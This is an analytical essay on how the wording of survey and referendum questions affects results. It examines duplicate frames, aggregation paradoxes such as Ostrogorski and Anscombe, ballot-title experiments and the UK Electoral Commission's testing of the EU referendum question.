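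Exact copies can also take weight from neighbouring frames. Suppose two frames are a distance of 1 apart, so they share some voting points and split their combined weight evenly. Duplicating one of them gives that frame and its copy together about 56 percent of the combined weight. The scheme therefore meets the strict requirement in the welfare example only because "welfare" is so far away.

When weights come from endorsements, the organiser applies the endorsement shares to everyone's answers, whereas in the earlier procedure each person's choice affected only their own. People who would have endorsed "assistance to the poor" may split between it and its copy, but the two shares still add up to 60 percent. The copy does change the result if some people choose at random. If 30 percent do so and the rest divide 60 to 40 as before, "too little" gets 46.4 percent with two frames and 48.4 percent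 with three, because random choosers now pick a favourable frame two-thirds of the time. People can also endorse strategically under this method. A respondent who always wants more spending has a reason to endorse "assistance to the poor" whatever she thinks of the name, because her endorsement gives more weight to other people's answers under it.

Holding a vote on the frames and using only the winner would be much worse. "Assistance to the poor" would beat "welfare" by 60 to 40, and the official result would be 64 percent. But if someone added a copy of "assistance to the poor" and its supporters split evenly between the two versions, "welfare" would win with 40 percent against 30 and 30, and the official result would be 23 percent. Opponents of spending could thus win by adding a copy of the frame they dislike, just as Tideman won by nominating his rival's friend.

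Weighting frames by how often they occur in public debate is better justified than counting whatever frames the organiser happened to write. People mostly meet an issue in the words that politicians and journalists use, so a wording nobody uses should arguably have little effect. But anyone who can afford publicity can change the weights. With 300 mentions of "welfare" and 100 of "assistance to the poor", "too little" gets 33.3 percent. A campaign could give "too little" a majority by using press releases to raise mentions of "assistance to the poor" to 579. The organiser also has to choose which outlets to count, and over what period.

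The median frame protects against extreme results but not against duplicate frames. Suppose five frames give 23, 40, 48, 55 and 64 percent. If a harsher wording lowers the 23 to 5, the median stays at 48 while the mean falls from 46 to about 42. But adding two copies of the most favourable frame raises the median to 55 percent and reverses the result. Copies of a less extreme frame can also shift the median if enough of them fall on one side of it. Counting each cluster once before taking the median would prevent this, but it would bring back arguments about which frames belong in the same cluster.

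### How to recognise a duplicate

A reader cannot tell from wording alone whether two frames are duplicates. In a 1941 experiment by Rugg, 75 percent of people said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 54 percent said it should forbid them. Replacing one of these equivalent questions with the other could change the result of a vote.

Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, examined whether "forbid" and "allow" measure different attitudes. In one experiment on environmental issues and another on ethnic groups, the correlations suggested that the two verbs measure the same attitude, which people express differently on the answer scale. A later article, *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, concludes that the two questions are equally valid. The evidence of a shared attitude is a good reason to put "forbid" and "not allow" in the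 same cluster, so that one attitude does not count twice. But the two wordings give quite different results, so an organiser who discarded one as a duplicate would be choosing between those results.

Two frames with equal totals are not necessarily duplicates either. In the hospital example, both questions drew 60 percent support, but 80 percent of voters said yes to one and no to the other. Some voters expressed opposition only on the first question and others only on the second, so each question deserves some weight. If two frames each draw 64 percent support in a split ballot, anywhere from zero to 72 percent of people might answer them differently.

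Only a within-person design can narrow that range. But people often change their answers even when the question stays the same, so the organiser needs a baseline for how often that happens. One group could answer "assistance to the poor" twice, several weeks apart, while another answers "assistance to the poor" and "caring for the poor" with the same gap, half in each order. Carry-over from the first answer would make different frames look like duplicates, and the delay should reduce it. If 20 percent of the first group and 21 percent of the second change their answers, there is little reason to treat the names as separate frames. If 35 percent of the second group do, the names are not duplicates, even if their totals match.

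With 500 people in each group and a baseline of about 20 percent, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 5 points. A smaller study would miss even larger differences. Someone who wants to merge two of an opponent's frames therefore has an incentive to run a small study and report that it found no difference. To prevent this, an organiser could fix the sample size in advance and merge frames only when the data rule out any difference above a stated limit.

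Even after a good test, most of the pairs will probably be approximate duplicates. Exact clones are also rare in large elections, because some voters have unusual rankings. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how far two candidates are from being clones, for instance by the share of voters who do not rank them next to each other. With four or more candidates, removing one of two approximate clones can change the outcome under ranked pairs and two other rules that are independent of exact clones, however small that share is. But in data from Scottish local elections, figure skating and small deliberating juries, the closer two candidates were to being exact clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the outcome.

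Averages have a similar limit. If average support is 49.9 percent, almost any new frame could reverse the result, including a near-duplicate that draws slightly different answers. An organiser can reasonably expect a near-duplicate to barely change the average, but can't reasonably expect it never to change the winner.

### What the proofs cover

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study duplicates in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses the comparisons to learn a score for each answer. The researchers call an algorithm robust to approximate clones if the change in scores from adding an answer shrinks to zero as that answer gets closer to an existing one. They prove that the standard algorithm is not robust. Their version is robust because it weights each answer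 by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data.

They also give a small demonstration in which language models wrote descriptions of Paris and played the people judging them. Adding near-copies changed the topic the standard algorithm favoured from romance to art, but the weighted version's scores hardly changed.

The analogy with frames is loose in two ways. The near-copies in this work are options people choose between, like Tideman's candidates, while frames are ways of asking about those options. The proof also assumes that people give similar values to answers that are close together. If we measured the distance between frames by their wording, "forbid" and "not allow" would be close together but get very different answers, so the guarantee would not apply.

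How the weight is split between near-copies would then matter a great deal. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, an answer has 37.5 percent of the weight until a near-copy is added. The copy then gets 39.5 percent and the original 2.5 percent. The uneven split does little harm when both have nearly the same value. But if "forbid" and "not allow" split their weight in the same proportions, their combined result in Rugg's experiment would be about 55 percent or about 74 percent against the speeches, depending on which wording got the larger share. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object to this kind of weighting because it can give very different weights to items that are close together.

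Berriaud and Wattenhofer's own setting is closer to a cross-frame average. They treat each test task as a voter and see no need to weight all tasks equally. A weighted mean of task scores has the same form as a weighted mean of results under different frames. For Euclidean space, where distance is the length of a straight line, they prove that their formula gives every item some weight and treats symmetrically placed items alike. Items close together get similar weights, small movements change the weights only slightly, and adding a near-copy has almost no effect on items at least 2*r* away. These results also apply to frames if the organiser can place them in such a space. The proofs don't determine where to place the frames, because the choice of distance is left to the designer.

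They also show that if near-copies always share exactly the weight that one item would have had, nearly identical items must sometimes get unequal weights. In one example, a single item is far from a group of three near-copies, and each side gets half the total weight. If the three are equally far apart, symmetry gives each a sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two should count almost as one, so they get an eighth each and the third gets a quarter. As the group of three shrinks towards a single point, the two arrangements become practically identical, but their weights remain different.

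If the same people answered every frame, an organiser could base the distance between two frames on the share of people who answered them differently. Exact duplicates would then have a distance of zero, and frames close together would always have similar totals. If we treat each frame as a list of everyone's answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the square root of that share is a straight-line distance. But each respondent adds a dimension, and spheres in many dimensions barely overlap unless their centres nearly coincide. With 1,000 respondents and a radius of 0.5, two frames that only 10 people answered differently would count almost as unrelated frames. A much larger radius would fix this, but its size would be one more choice that could affect the result.

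### Duplicates and extreme frames under the other rules

Exact duplicate frames do not change the result under several of the other rules. A frame-invariant majority stays the same, and so does the count of consistent respondents, because everyone gives the same answer to both copies. When people choose a frame only for their own answer, it makes no difference which copy they pick.

A single extreme frame can affect the result much more under a rule that requires a majority in every frame than under an average. Suppose an option gets 58, 62 and 66 percent under three frames, and its opponents add a fourth under which it gets 45 percent. Under the majority rule, there is now no verdict and the default takes effect. An equally weighted average would fall only from 62 to about 58 percent, and the opponents would need eight copies of their frame to bring it below half. If each cluster of similar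 frames had equal weight instead, the eight copies would count as one frame, so the opponents would need eight distinct frames that were just as unfavourable.

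## Combining across people first or across frames first

Suppose a city asks residents whether to close a street to cars. It uses three frames, which mention cleaner air, road safety and outdoor cafés. The residents fall into five groups of equal size, and the next table shows how each group would answer.

| Group | Cleaner air | Road safety | Outdoor cafés | Answer under most frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
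| A | Yes | No | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | No | Yes | No |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share saying yes | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

If the organiser combines across people first, each frame gets one result. "Yes" gets 60 percent under all three frames, so it is a frame-invariant majority. If the organiser combines across frames first, each person gets one result, the answer they give most often. "No" then wins, because 60 percent of people say "no" under most frames.

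The cross-frame average is 60 percent for yes. Only groups D and E answer consistently, and they all say yes. Under frame endorsement, the result depends on groups A, B and C. If a share *q* of them endorse the frame under which they say yes, support is 40 + 60*q* percent, anywhere from 40 to 100. Yes wins if *q* is more than a sixth.

"No" can win with only six of the 15 answers in the table because it wins groups A, B and C by two answers to one, while "yes" wins groups D and E by three to none and gains nothing from the wider margin. Gerrymandering works the same way. A different set of people also makes up the 60 percent who say "yes" under each frame. *Complexities of Majority Voting* notes more generally that several distinct majorities usually exist when people vote on more than one issue.

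Accepting only what holds under every frame can therefore mean requiring a majority under each frame or, more strictly, requiring that more than half of people each say yes under every frame. Closing the street passes the first test with 60 percent but fails the second, because only 40 percent of people say yes under every frame.

### The Ostrogorski, Anscombe and doctrinal paradoxes

The street example is the Ostrogorski paradox with frames in place of issues. *Two-stage discrete aggregation* (Nermuth, 1992) gives a version from Daudt and Rae (1976) in which a Red and a Black party disagree on three issues. The voters form five equal groups. Three groups each agree with the Reds on a different two issues, and the other two agree with the Blacks on all three. If everyone votes for the party they agree with on more issues, the Reds win with 60 percent, although on each issue 60 percent of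 voters prefer the Black position. Moisei Ostrogorski complained in 1912 that parties put so many questions in their programmes that nobody can tell which measures have majority support.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe published a similar paradox in 1976, in which most voters are on the losing side of most votes. In an example from Plus Magazine, five people vote on decorating the house, tidying the garden and buying a TV. Ali, Bob and Carla each say yes to a different two of the three proposals, and the other two people say no to everything. Each proposal loses by three votes to two, so Ali, Bob and Carla each lose two votes out of three. In *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe’s Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer treat this as a special case of the Ostrogorski paradox, in which the package made up of the majority position on each issue may lose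 a direct vote to another package. In Anscombe's case, that package also lacks majority support.

Losing under most frames is a weaker complaint than losing on most issues. Ali wanted both a decorated house and a tidy garden, and he gets neither. Group A in the street example says no under two of the three frames, but the city has only one decision to make, which is whether to close the street. A government could hold referendums on three separate issues and carry out all three results, but an organiser who gets conflicting results from the two orders of combination can carry out only one of them.

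The doctrinal paradox concerns reasons for a verdict. The post *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* explains it with three judges deciding whether a defendant broke a contract. He broke it if he had a duty not to do something and did it anyway. One judge accepts both claims, another accepts only that he had the duty, and the third accepts only that he did it. Two of the three judges accept each claim, but only one finds that he broke the contract. Bonnefon's case of the competent and motivated employee has the same structure.

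Pigozzi (2005), in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, distinguishes this from the Ostrogorski paradox. The judges' majority views contradict one another, whereas the Ostrogorski result depends on the level at which votes are added up. She argues that the two are still similar enough to call for the same aggregation method. An important difference for frames is that the law specifies how each judge gets from the two claims to a verdict, but group A has no such rule for turning one yes and two noes into a single answer, so an organiser who records group A as a no is inferring that answer.

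Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker group the Ostrogorski and Anscombe paradoxes with others in which the whole does not equal the sum of its parts.

### When the order makes no difference

Averages avoid the conflict. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if person *i* says yes under frame *j* and 0 otherwise. Give each person a weight *p*ᵢ and each frame a weight *w*ⱼ, with each set of weights adding up to 1. Then

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ (Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢⱼ) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ (Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ),

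because both sides add up the same terms, *p*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ. In the street example, the average over frames is (60 + 60 + 60)/3, or 60 percent. The average over groups is (⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ + 1 + 1)/5, which is also 60 percent.

Majority rule gives a different result because it rounds at each stage. Group A's average is a third, which majority rule rounds to zero before combining the groups. Nermuth illustrates this with two students who each take four exams in each of five subjects. Grades run from 1, the best, to 5. The university averages each student's grades within each subject and rounds, then averages the subject grades and rounds again. One student has six 1s, ten 2s and four 3s, and gets an overall grade of 1. The other has thirteen 1s, five 2s and two 3s, and gets a 2. Averaging all 20 grades at once and rounding only at the end would give the first student a 2 and the second a 1.

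Medians have the same weakness. Suppose each yes in the table means "spend $20 million" and each no means "spend $10 million". The median is $20 million under every frame, so combining across people first gives $20 million. The median within each group is $10 million for three groups and $20 million for two, so combining across frames first gives $10 million. The mean is $16 million either way.

Even with averages, the two orders are sure to agree only if the frame weights are the same for everyone. Suppose groups A, B and C each endorse the frame under which they say yes, while D and E divide their endorsements evenly among the frames. If each person's answers are weighted by that person's own endorsements, yes gets 100 percent. But each frame receives a third of all endorsements, so weighting the frames by these shares gives 60 percent. Now suppose A endorses road safety, B outdoor cafés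 and C cleaner air, which are frames under which they say no. The first method then gives 40 percent, while the second still gives 60.

Missing answers can change the weights unintentionally. Suppose half the public says yes under one frame and has no opinion under another, while everyone else says no under both. If the organiser leaves out missing answers and averages across people first, yes gets 50 percent under the first frame and zero under the second, which averages to 25 percent. If the organiser averages each person's answers first, half the public scores 100 percent and the rest score zero, which averages to 50 percent. An organiser who expects many people to have no opinion should decide in advance how to count those responses.

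Nermuth proves that the trouble with majority rule extends to practically every other rule that returns a yes or no at each stage. He requires that the result at each stage match the answers when they are all the same, that it not depend on who gave which answer, and that changing an answer from no to yes never change the result from yes to no. Only two rules meet these conditions and give the same result however the answers are grouped. One returns yes only if every answer in the table is yes, and the other returns no only if every answer is no. Under the first rule, one resident who said no under one frame could keep the street open.

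An organiser could make the order irrelevant by dropping the condition that treats all answers alike and counting only the answers given under one frame. But the result would then depend on a single wording of the question.

### Rankings that respect both people and frames

A related theorem covers answers on a continuous scale, such as support from 0 to 100. In *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026) trace it to a 1948 article by André Nataf on adding up the inputs of many producers. They credit the most general version to the economists Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato (2015).

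Imagine ranking every possible table of answers by how much public support it shows, where a table has at least two people and two frames. The theorem assumes that the ranking is complete, has no cycles and is continuous, so that tiny changes in the answers cannot cause a sudden jump. It also assumes that:

- raising any single answer raises the table in the ranking;
- each person's row of answers has its own ranking, which does not depend on what other people say, and replacing a row with a higher-ranked one raises the table;
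- each frame's column of answers has its own ranking, which does not depend on the answers under other frames, and replacing a column with a higher-ranked one raises the table.

A ranking meets all these conditions if and only if it orders tables by a sum of the form

Σᵢ Σⱼ *V*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢⱼ),

where each *V*ᵢⱼ is continuous and increasing. Each answer adds its own amount to the total, whatever the other answers are. If the organiser also ranks everyone's rows by the same standard and all the columns by the same standard, Li and colleagues show that the amount becomes *p*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*U*(*x*ᵢⱼ). That is a weighted average with a fixed weight for each person and each frame.

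This is a strong argument for averaging, but it leaves open the weights of the frames and the choice of *U*, which can stretch the scale. If *U* squares each answer, a score of 80 counts four times as much as a score of 40. The theorem also assumes continuous answers and a ranking of every possible table. For yes-or-no results at each stage, Nermuth's theorem applies instead.

Scoring each frame separately and adding the scores cannot reward people for answering consistently. Suppose a cautious organiser instead scores each person by their lowest answer and adds up those scores. Two people answer on a scale from 0 to 10 under two frames. If one person answers 10 both times and the other answers 0 both times, the total is 10. If one answers 10 and then 0 while the other answers 0 and then 10, the total is 0. The average under each frame is 5 in both cases, so the organiser cannot judge the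 answers under one frame without knowing who gave which answer under the other.

Li and colleagues conclude that an organiser who wants a score to depend on how answers combine must give up either judging each person separately or judging each frame separately. They argue that separate judgement makes most sense for mutually exclusive events, because events that cannot both happen cannot affect each other. They do not discuss survey frames, but their argument seems to apply to a referendum that will use one randomly drawn frame. Only one of the possible votes will take place, so it is natural to assess each frame by itself. The argument applies less well when the organiser wants to know what each person thinks, because the answers under all the frames are then evidence about the same person.

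### What a split ballot cannot detect

A split ballot gives the organiser the totals under each frame, but not how each person would answer across the frames. The five groups produce 60 percent yes under each of the three frames, and so does a public in which 60 percent always say yes and 40 percent always say no. In that second public, both orders of combination favour yes.

The same totals could come from a public in which anywhere from 10 to 60 percent of people say no under most frames. The table shows the 60 percent case. In the 10 percent case, 10 percent always say no and the remaining 90 percent divide into three equal groups, each of which says no under a different frame. A split ballot cannot distinguish between these publics, however many people it includes.

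Asking each person under two of the three frames would not be enough either. A new public could also have five equal groups, with one that always says no, one that always says yes, and three that each say no under just one frame, a different one for each group. For any two frames, 40 percent of people would say yes to both, 20 percent no to both, and 20 percent each yes to only the first or only the second. The original public produces the same figures, but 80 percent of people in the new public say yes under most frames, compared with 40 percent in the original. To find this difference, the organiser has to ask the same people under all three frames, which makes carry-over harder to avoid.

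The totals can sometimes rule out a conflict. With three frames, a person who says no under most of them says no at least twice. If more than half the public did this, more than a third of all answers would be no. So if yes averages at least two-thirds across the frames, most people cannot be saying no under most frames. The threshold is 70 percent with five frames and approaches 75 percent as the number of frames grows.

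The two orders also agree if frame monotonicity holds across the whole set, so that anyone who says yes under one frame also says yes under every more favourable one. With an odd number of frames, each person's most common answer is then their answer under the middle frame. The option that wins under the middle frame also wins under most frames, so both orders give the same result. In the General Social Survey example, the middle of the three names would be "assistance to the poor". If monotonicity holds, 64 percent say "too little" under most of the names.

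The street example breaks this condition, because changing the frame from cleaner air to road safety changes group A's answer to no and group B's to yes. Goldin and Reck's formula would count everyone as consistent, as it did in the hospital example.

The strict form of the paradox cannot occur with only two frames. People who answer yes under one frame and no under the other add equally to both sides, so if yes has a majority under both frames, more people must say yes twice than no twice. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* calculates that, with a large electorate, the probability is always below 2 percent for three issues and nearly zero for four. This is reassuring about elections but weaker evidence about surveys. The figures cover only the strict form, in which the results on all the issues go against the winner. They also come from models of how voters form opinions on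 issues, whereas a campaign could deliberately write each frame to win over a different group.

### Arguments for each order

The main argument for combining across frames first is that people, unlike frames, have a claim to be counted. Each resident is entitled to one vote on the plan for the street, and still has only one interest in the result after answering under all three frames the organiser invented. On this view, it is a mistake to accept a plan because it wins all three polls if most residents oppose it more often than they support it.

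But "more often" depends on the organiser's list of frames. If the organiser adds two copies of the frame about cleaner air, group A says yes under three of the five frames. Sixty percent of people now say yes under most frames, and the result reverses. Combining across people first gives the same result as before, because support is 60 percent under every frame. An organiser who reduces each person's answers to their majority answer therefore needs to deal with duplicate frames before doing so.

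The most common answer can also misrepresent what a person would want after considering everything. Suppose groups A, B and C each care about only one benefit of closing the street and forget it when the question does not mention it. With all three benefits in mind, everyone would say yes. Now suppose that, as in the hospital example, each question instead mentions two of three drawbacks, and groups A, B and C each say yes only when the one that affects them is left out. These answers produce the same table, but with all the drawbacks in mind, 60 percent would say no. Neither order of combining can distinguish the two cases. Letting people see all the frames before they choose one might distinguish them, if their choices are reliable.

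Combining across people first has practical advantages. Each person answers once, so there is no carry-over. The result under each frame is an ordinary poll, so a critic who doubts the 60 percent for road safety can repeat it with a new sample, without access to anybody's other answers. Combining across frames first requires the organiser to link each person's answers, which could threaten the secret ballot in a binding vote. Ten yes-or-no frames allow 1,024 patterns of answers, so someone buying votes could tell each voter to use a different pattern and then look for it in the published records.

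These advantages do not rebut the claim that people should be the unit, but they matter more when the two orders of combining are unlikely to conflict. If support averages well above two-thirds, or the frames clearly push everyone in the same direction, a split ballot is enough. Otherwise, the organiser could also ask a smaller sample the question under every frame, some weeks apart. If most people in that sample say no under most frames while yes wins every poll, the organiser will at least know that the result depends on the order of combining.

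How the organiser presents the results may affect which order people find natural. Li and colleagues suggest that displaying a table in two stages encourages readers to judge it one stage at a time, and that a planner could use this to make a policy more acceptable. A newspaper that prints three polls side by side encourages readers to conclude that the public wants to close the street. If it prints profiles of five residents, three of whom mostly say no, readers may well conclude that the public does not.

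## Who writes the frames and how the set is chosen

Every rule for combining answers needs a list of frames, so an organiser who can no longer get the result they want by choosing one wording may still get it by choosing the list. In an earlier example, support for an option averaged 54 percent over a large pool of frames, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Suppose an opponent of the option privately tests ten of these frames and submits only the five with the lowest support. Those five will average about 49.6 percent, so the option will lose about as often as it wins. If the opponent tests twenty frames and submits the lowest five, the expected average is 46.7 percent. Anyone who sees only the finished set will see five different frames and a neutral rule for combining them, but not the tests used to select them.

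### Ballot titles on same-sex marriage

Many American ballot measures have a short title above the question, and officials sometimes disagree about who may write it. Minnesota's legislature wrote the titles for two constitutional amendments on the November 2012 ballot, one defining marriage and one about voter registration. The secretary of state, Mark Ritchie, claimed the choice belonged to his office. MPR News, in *Who gets to pick the title for a ballot question?* (2012), expected the state's Supreme Court to decide.

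In *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions*, Hastings and Cann (2014) showed 828 people a ballot question on banning same-sex marriage, titled either "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry" or "Protect Marriage". The first title closely resembles the official title of Proposition 8, which California's voters passed in 2008. Participants could vote yes, vote no or abstain. About 39 percent voted for the ban under the first title and slightly more than 50 percent under the second, according to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, *State ballot questions and the power of wording*.

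Few people changed sides. The titles mainly affected whether existing supporters of the measure voted at all. The effect was large among people without a college education and small or absent among those with one, whereas Rasinski found that the names of spending programmes affected both groups. An organiser who averages such results has to decide whether to count a person who votes under one title and abstains under the other as half a supporter.

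If we take the second figure as 51 percent, the two titles average 45 percent and the measure fails. Supporters who controlled the set could reverse that result by adding a third title, if they found one that drew more than 60 percent.

Campaigns can weaken these effects. Before California's 2010 election, a court ordered changes to the ballot language for two propositions, but Fresno County kept the old wording. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (Binder, Childers and Johnson, 2015) compares Fresno's results with those from the rest of the state. The wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, a little-noticed measure about tax revenues. It had no statistically significant effect on the vote on Proposition 23, a heavily contested measure that would have overturned the state's global-warming law. Fresno's voters may differ from other Californians, and the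 wording may have affected the Proposition 23 vote without the study detecting it. Still, the choice of frames probably matters most when a question gets little publicity, and few people will then check how the organiser chose them.

### Official testing in the United Kingdom

In the UK, the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires the Electoral Commission, an independent body, to publish its views on whether a proposed referendum question is intelligible. Parliament can then take those views into account before the vote.

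In 2015 the government proposed to ask "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "yes" and "no". The Electoral Commission (2015) consulted campaigners, academics and plain-language experts, and hired a research agency to hold five focus groups and 89 interviews. People understood the question, but some thought it was biased because it mentioned only remaining and made "yes" the answer for the status quo. The Commission did not consider the question "significantly leading", but worried that people who wanted to leave might not accept a vote to remain. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing the answers with "remain" and "leave".

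The Commission had already proposed that version in 2013, when research participants found it the most neutral one tested, according to the New Statesman (2013). An LSE blog post quotes the Commission's finding that some perceived bias remained in every yes-or-no version that made the UK's current membership clear. The BBC reported in *EU referendum* that ministers promised to adopt the new wording. In a poll listed by What UK Thinks under *What do you think of the new wording from the Electoral Commission*, 40 percent approved of the change, 12 percent disapproved and 44 percent did neither.

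Under this procedure the government drafts the question, the Electoral Commission advises and Parliament decides. The Commission explained in *Referendum on law-making powers of the National Assembly for Wales* (2010) that it could suggest changes to a question's language and structure but could not alter its substance or introduce new factors into the debate. It therefore can't add a consideration that the government left out. The Commission also has limited time for testing, so it had not fully tested the "remain or leave" question when it proposed it in 2013, and it could not test parts of its suggested redraft for Wales.

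The interviews also don't measure how a wording changes the vote. The Welsh research examined how people understood the question and deliberately did not examine how they would vote. For the European question, two polling companies tested the effect on votes by giving each version to half their sample. Number Cruncher Politics, in *UK EU referendum*, reports that ICM found an 18-point lead for "yes" and a 10-point lead for "remain". ComRes found leads of 27 and 18 points. If each version went to about 500 people, chance alone could produce a difference of about 12 points in either poll, but it is less likely to explain why both polls found such similar differences, of 8 and 9 points.

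Leave won the 2016 referendum by less than 4 points, so an effect of 8 or 9 points on the lead would have been large enough to change the result. But the polls were taken a year before the vote, and Binder and colleagues' results suggest that a long, heated campaign may have weakened the effect.

The same side led under both questions in both polls. If the organiser had been looking for an answer that held under both questions in mid-2015, nobody would have needed to decide which question was neutral.

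### Letting each side write a frame

Official testing usually ends with one question. A city that wants several could ask each side for its best frame, so that officials don't make the choice. In Houston polls, the amendment drew about 70 percent support under the description Blum favoured and 47.5 percent under the one Lanier favoured. The average is about 59 percent, so the amendment would have passed if the city had averaged the two.

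What each side writes will depend on how the organiser combines the answers. If an option needs a majority under every frame, only the opponents' frame matters, because support for the option is lower under it. The defenders of the default then effectively write the question, even though both sides were invited to write.

A cross-frame average counts the answers given under both frames, so each side gains by making its own frame as extreme as the rules allow. The extremes cancel only if the sides are equally good at writing them. Frame endorsement gives the sides a better incentive. A frame gains votes only if people whose answers change between frames choose it over the rival frame, so each side has a reason to write one that undecided people will regard as fair.

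Someone must also decide who the sides are. On spending for the poor, supporters of an increase and supporters of cuts might each submit a frame, leaving out people content with current spending. Both sides may also avoid an awkward subject, such as which taxes would pay for an increase. People without an organisation, including many who receive the money, may have nobody to write a frame for them.

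### Open calls and random draws

An open call lets anyone submit a frame, and a lottery then picks, say, five. The organiser can't quietly drop an inconvenient frame, but anyone who can produce enough submissions can influence the draw.

The consultation on the European question shows that an open invitation can draw an uneven response. Renwick and Hazell, in *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions*, describe many submissions from the public that repeated or echoed the one from UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the EU. A significant number arrived within a day or two of UKIP's. Labour, which wanted to remain, made no official submission. The Commission noted that the responses did not necessarily represent the public, but cited them when explaining its recommendation. Renwick and Hazell suggest that when only one side responds, the Commission could investigate further, for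 instance by consulting experts on campaigning or marketing.

That consultation asked for comments on a draft, but a call for frames could attract the same kind of response. If 90 percent of the submissions came from one campaign, all five frames in a random draw of five would come from that campaign 59 percent of the time. Merging duplicate frames before the draw would help, but the organiser would again face the difficulty of recognising them. Limiting each person to one submission would help less, because a campaign can mobilise thousands of people. The organiser could also sort the submissions by side and draw equally from each group, but would then have to decide which side each frame favours.

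### Panels chosen by lot

A panel of randomly chosen citizens has no campaign to run and is harder to flood with submissions, but it depends on the staff who select its briefing papers and speakers. A small panel can also disagree with most of the public by chance. If 55 percent of the public favours an option, a random panel of 15 will have a majority against it about 35 percent of the time.

The Welsh research suggests that such panels may be better at judging frames than at writing them. When researchers asked participants for alternative wordings, very few suggested any. Hardly anyone could replace "devolved areas", because hardly anyone knew what it meant, and some read it as "deprived areas". But some participants usefully pointed out that "Do you agree" can sound like "Do you agree with me", which makes "no" the harder answer. They did so only after researchers had asked them to look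 for leading language, and being asked may make people more likely to find bias.

An organiser could guard against a one-sided panel by having members answer the value question privately at the start, then admitting a frame only if most members on each side consider it fair. This would probably exclude slurs, but it might also exclude any frame about a consideration that only one side takes seriously, such as waste in public programmes, even though disagreement over it may be what divides the public.

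### Varying listed features of the question

An organiser can list features of the question and combine them systematically instead of asking for whole frames. Kalton and Schuman's review covers many such features, including question length, answer order and preceding questions. It also covers offering a middle answer, but this changes the options and so creates a different question rather than a new frame.

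For spending on the poor, the list of features might contain the programme's name, the order of the answers, the preceding question, the length of the introduction and whether it mentions the current budget. Two versions of each feature make 32 possible frames. In a sample of 1,000, only about 31 people see each frame, too few to learn much about any one frame. But about 500 people see each version of a feature, enough to estimate the feature's average effect to within about 6 points. The design can reveal an influence that neither side thought to exploit.

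Whoever writes the frames has a lot of control over the combined answer. All 32 frames use either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", so the result may depend almost entirely on those two names even though the set looks broad. Adding "caring for the poor" as a third name would cut the share of frames that use "welfare" from a half to a third. The method also leaves out any consideration that nobody listed. A designer in 1950 who varied every word of the question about Communist reporters would still have missed the effect of reciprocity unless the list included the question about American reporters in Russia.

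### Deciding which frames to admit

All of these procedures need a way to reject a frame that misleads people. In the Welsh study, a small number of participants answered "no" because they thought the referendum was about independence or new tax powers, which they opposed. They told the researchers they would have answered "yes" if they had understood the question. An organiser can test a frame for the same problem by asking people what would happen after each result, correcting their mistakes and checking whether their answers change.

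The Commission's suggested redraft told voters that the Assembly could not make laws on tax, whatever the result. On this evidence, the correction would have helped the "yes" side. It was still fair because it removed a factual error, so a good admission rule can't require every correction to leave the result unchanged. UKIP and True Wales, a group campaigning for a "no", objected to any explanatory text above the question, arguing that it could sway voters.

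A ban on false statements excludes some slanted frames but still allows a good deal of slanted language. "Eliminate the right of same-sex couples to marry" was accurate in California in 2008, when such couples could legally marry, but would have been false in a state where they could not. "Protect marriage" makes no claim that a fact-checker could easily refute. Hastings and Cann note that state laws often ban argumentative titles, but that argumentativeness is "in the eye of the beholder". Such bans therefore give wide discretion to whoever enforces them.

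It can be even harder to say whether a frame changes the question. In Wales, the experts disagreed about what the question was. Emyr Jones Parry, who had chaired an inquiry into the Assembly's powers, thought the main issue was how fast law-making should move to Wales. Others thought it was whether the UK Parliament should keep a role. True Wales thought voters were choosing whether the Assembly or the UK Parliament should make laws. Anyone who treated one of these as the real question could have rejected the other two as changes of subject.

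A more workable rule is that two frames express the same question if any given answer would lead to the same action under both. All three Welsh versions pass, because a "yes" to any of them would bring the same legal provisions into force. In a survey on welfare, the organiser could attach each name to the same list of programmes and the same proposed budget. This would make the comparison cleaner, but people who had read the list might react less to the names, so we would learn less about how they respond to the words alone.

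If each side can veto a frame, both may reject everything the other writes. It is safer to admit every frame unless someone shows that it is false or has different consequences from the others, and to require the deciding body to publish its reasons for each refusal. The organiser could also put the refused questions to a small extra sample and publish those answers separately, so that readers would know whether the refusals had affected the result.

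### Why balanced wording is not enough

Balancing a question usually means giving each answer equal prominence. The General Social Survey does this by offering "too much", "too little" and "about the right amount", but responses still differ by around 40 points depending on which of its two names for spending on the poor the question uses. Mentioning every answer does not balance the considerations that the rest of the question brings to mind.

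Renwick and Hazell accept that the European question did not seem to push voters in the polling station either way, but they doubt it was equally useful to the two campaigns. "Leave" made a good slogan, and two groups had already put it in their names, while the main group on the other side called itself Britain Stronger in Europe. A question can therefore be balanced for the voter reading it and still help one side in the months before the vote.

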